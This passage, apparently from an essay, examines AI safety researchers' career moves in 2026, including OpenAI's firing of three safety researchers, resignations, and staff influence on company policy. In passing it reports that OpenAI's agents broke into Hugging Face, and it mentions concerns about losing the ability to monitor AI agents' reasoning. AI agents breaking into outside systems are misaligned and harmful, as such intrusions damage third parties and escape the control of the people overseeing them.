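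On 1 October 2026, OpenAI said it had dismissed three researchers. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026) confirmed the dismissals, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026) named the three as Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. All three had recently posted about the dangers of AI. Because they did not choose to leave, their cases don't explain why researchers move between safety and capabilities, but they are relevant to the risks of safety work.

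OpenAI says the researchers who lost their jobs broke its rules on sensitive information and that it did not punish anyone for raising concerns. Its security staff suspected them of telling an outside safety researcher about the internal design of its models. According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which carries a Wall Street Journal report, the company examined the researchers' phones and found that some had used disappearing messages.

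The three deny leaking anything and say they never received a written explanation. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, a non-profit that was investigating how OpenAI's agents had broken into the software company Hugging Face. In a post reproduced by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he said he was told he had been fired over how he communicated with METR. He added that talking to METR was his job. He believes the real reason was his warnings that people were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think.

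Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without the evidence behind OpenAI's investigation, but the effect on colleagues doesn't depend entirely on which one is. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* describes a letter in which the three warned that former colleagues had become afraid to speak. OpenAI replied that it agreed with their recommendations and would keep working with outside evaluators, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Safety researchers who need outside contacts to do their work and to be known beyond their company may still decide to have fewer of them.

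### What the moves say about the predictions

The voluntary moves can be compared with the predictions from the models of personal reputation:

| Person and year | Standing before the move | Alone or with others | How the person presented it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio, 2023 | World-famous | Around the same time as Hinton | A change of mind |
| Schulman, 2024 | Co-founder of a laboratory | Alone | A closer focus on alignment |
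| Leike, 2024 | Head of a team | Within hours of Sutskever | The same work at a better place |
| Founders of Mechanize, 2025 | Known among forecasters | Three together | A route to economic growth |
| Sharma, 2026 | Head of a team | Same week as Hitzig | A matter of values |
| Coxon, 2026 | Little known | Alone, with public support from colleagues | A warning |

Senior researchers seem to move freely. Bengio could take up safety without asking permission, and Schulman changed employers twice in about six months. But the table would leave out obscure people who moved just as freely (Coxon became known only because he resigned), so it cannot show that seniority made moving easier.

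Prendergast and Stole's model predicts that senior people rarely reverse themselves openly. Bengio did, and Ngo has written that he is horrified by how readily he once deferred to powerful people. These two exceptions don't refute the model, because it allows for rare reversals and they come from a group chosen for being newsworthy. The researchers in Ngo's history fit the prediction better, since they described building chatbots as a continuation of alignment work, though they may have sincerely believed this.

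Departures clustered in May 2024, February 2026 and September 2026. In that last month, David Robinson of OpenAI's Safety Systems team also resigned and criticised the company in The Atlantic, according to Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026). The clusters could reflect herding, or colleagues could have been reacting to the same events, such as the loss of computing power or the summer's hacking incidents. The prediction was also about people moving back to capabilities. Only the founders of Mechanize arguably did that as a group, and start-ups often have several founders anyway.

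A public exit can improve a researcher's standing, at least if they were already well placed. Leike criticised his employer and had a senior job at its closest rival within weeks. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company and became one of the best-known critics of the AI companies. Jan Kulveit, who helps run a small alignment group in Prague, pointed out in a comment on Ngo's post that Kokotajlo's fame depends on having joined OpenAI, and that someone with the foresight never to join would have had trouble getting noticed.

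Kulveit's own group had ideas in early 2023 for getting more out of language models, but decided not to publish them. He says the group received almost no credit for this and had trouble keeping staff and raising money until 2026. Because outsiders can see a researcher leave a famous company but can't see her withhold useful capabilities research, a researcher who cares about both safety and her reputation has a reason to join a laboratory first, much as advocates of starting in capabilities work recommend.

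Whether a laboratory job helps a researcher's reputation also depends on who is judging. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that among the people immediately around him, having worked at a laboratory is "a pretty big hit to your reputation", especially if the work was on capabilities. Another commenter noticed that Ngo appears in far more recorded talks than Scott Garrabrant, a theorist respected in the same circles. But Garrabrant's work is very technical, and some researchers dislike giving talks.

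Returns are rare in these cases, and Schulman's is the only clear one from safety to capabilities. Ngo's case is slightly different, since he left DeepMind in 2020 for conceptual research at Cambridge and then joined OpenAI in 2021. Most of the other moves are less than three years old, too recent to show whether people will go back. Rejoining an AI company would also be embarrassing for someone who had told millions of people that these companies were gambling with their lives.

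### Staff pressure in 2026

Talking about catastrophic risk inside the companies has become much easier. A former member of DeepMind's communications and policy staff, commenting on Ngo's post, recalls that around 2018 the company advised researchers to dismiss questions about existential risk as science-fiction alarmism. Changing that advice took months of argument, and supporting safety only gradually began to raise a person's status. According to Ngo, DeepMind's safety team also had trouble recruiting and mainly hired people without a conventional machine learning background.

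The reaction to Coxon's resignation in September 2026 was very different. Other researchers had resigned with similar warnings, but Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, notes that this time important staff still at Anthropic publicly agreed. One of them, Evan Hubinger, who leads its Alignment Science team, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%.

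Less prominent employees took a position too. More than 1,000 people at AI companies signed the "pacing the frontier" petition, which asked the American government to slow the development of AI. In a post quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Wang guessed that the signatories made up 8 to 10% of all frontier laboratory staff. If she is right, about nine in ten did not sign, and nobody knows how many of them disagreed with the petition and how many feared for their jobs.

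This pressure seems to have had some effect on policy. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reports that staff say they helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state legislators. The company backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, an independent audit bill in California. Its president, Greg Brockman, also dropped plans to give another $25 million to a political group that some researchers had criticised. But the companies might have changed their positions anyway, because political opposition to AI was growing and the safety incidents had drawn public attention. OpenAI attributes its positions to what it sees in its own technology.

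Curi attributes the researchers' influence to their scarcity. An OpenAI investor told her that companies must take safety seriously to keep the best researchers. Much of this influence therefore belongs to the people a company needs to build better models. A capabilities researcher who worries about safety may have more say than a safety researcher with the same worries. The October dismissals came when staff influence was most visible. Marks expects employees' influence to shrink quickly as AI does more of the research.

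The companies have made some of the changes that safety researchers wanted. In October, Anthropic agreed to give METR's staff access similar to an employee's, though it told its own staff not to share the design of its models with them. On 2 December, Amodei announced several measures to slow the development of Anthropic's next generation of models for safety reasons, according to IT之家. Safety arguments evidently now influence the companies, but much less is public about whether safety teams have gained computing power, promotions or the authority to stop a project. Those gains would matter more to someone deciding whether to join a safety team.
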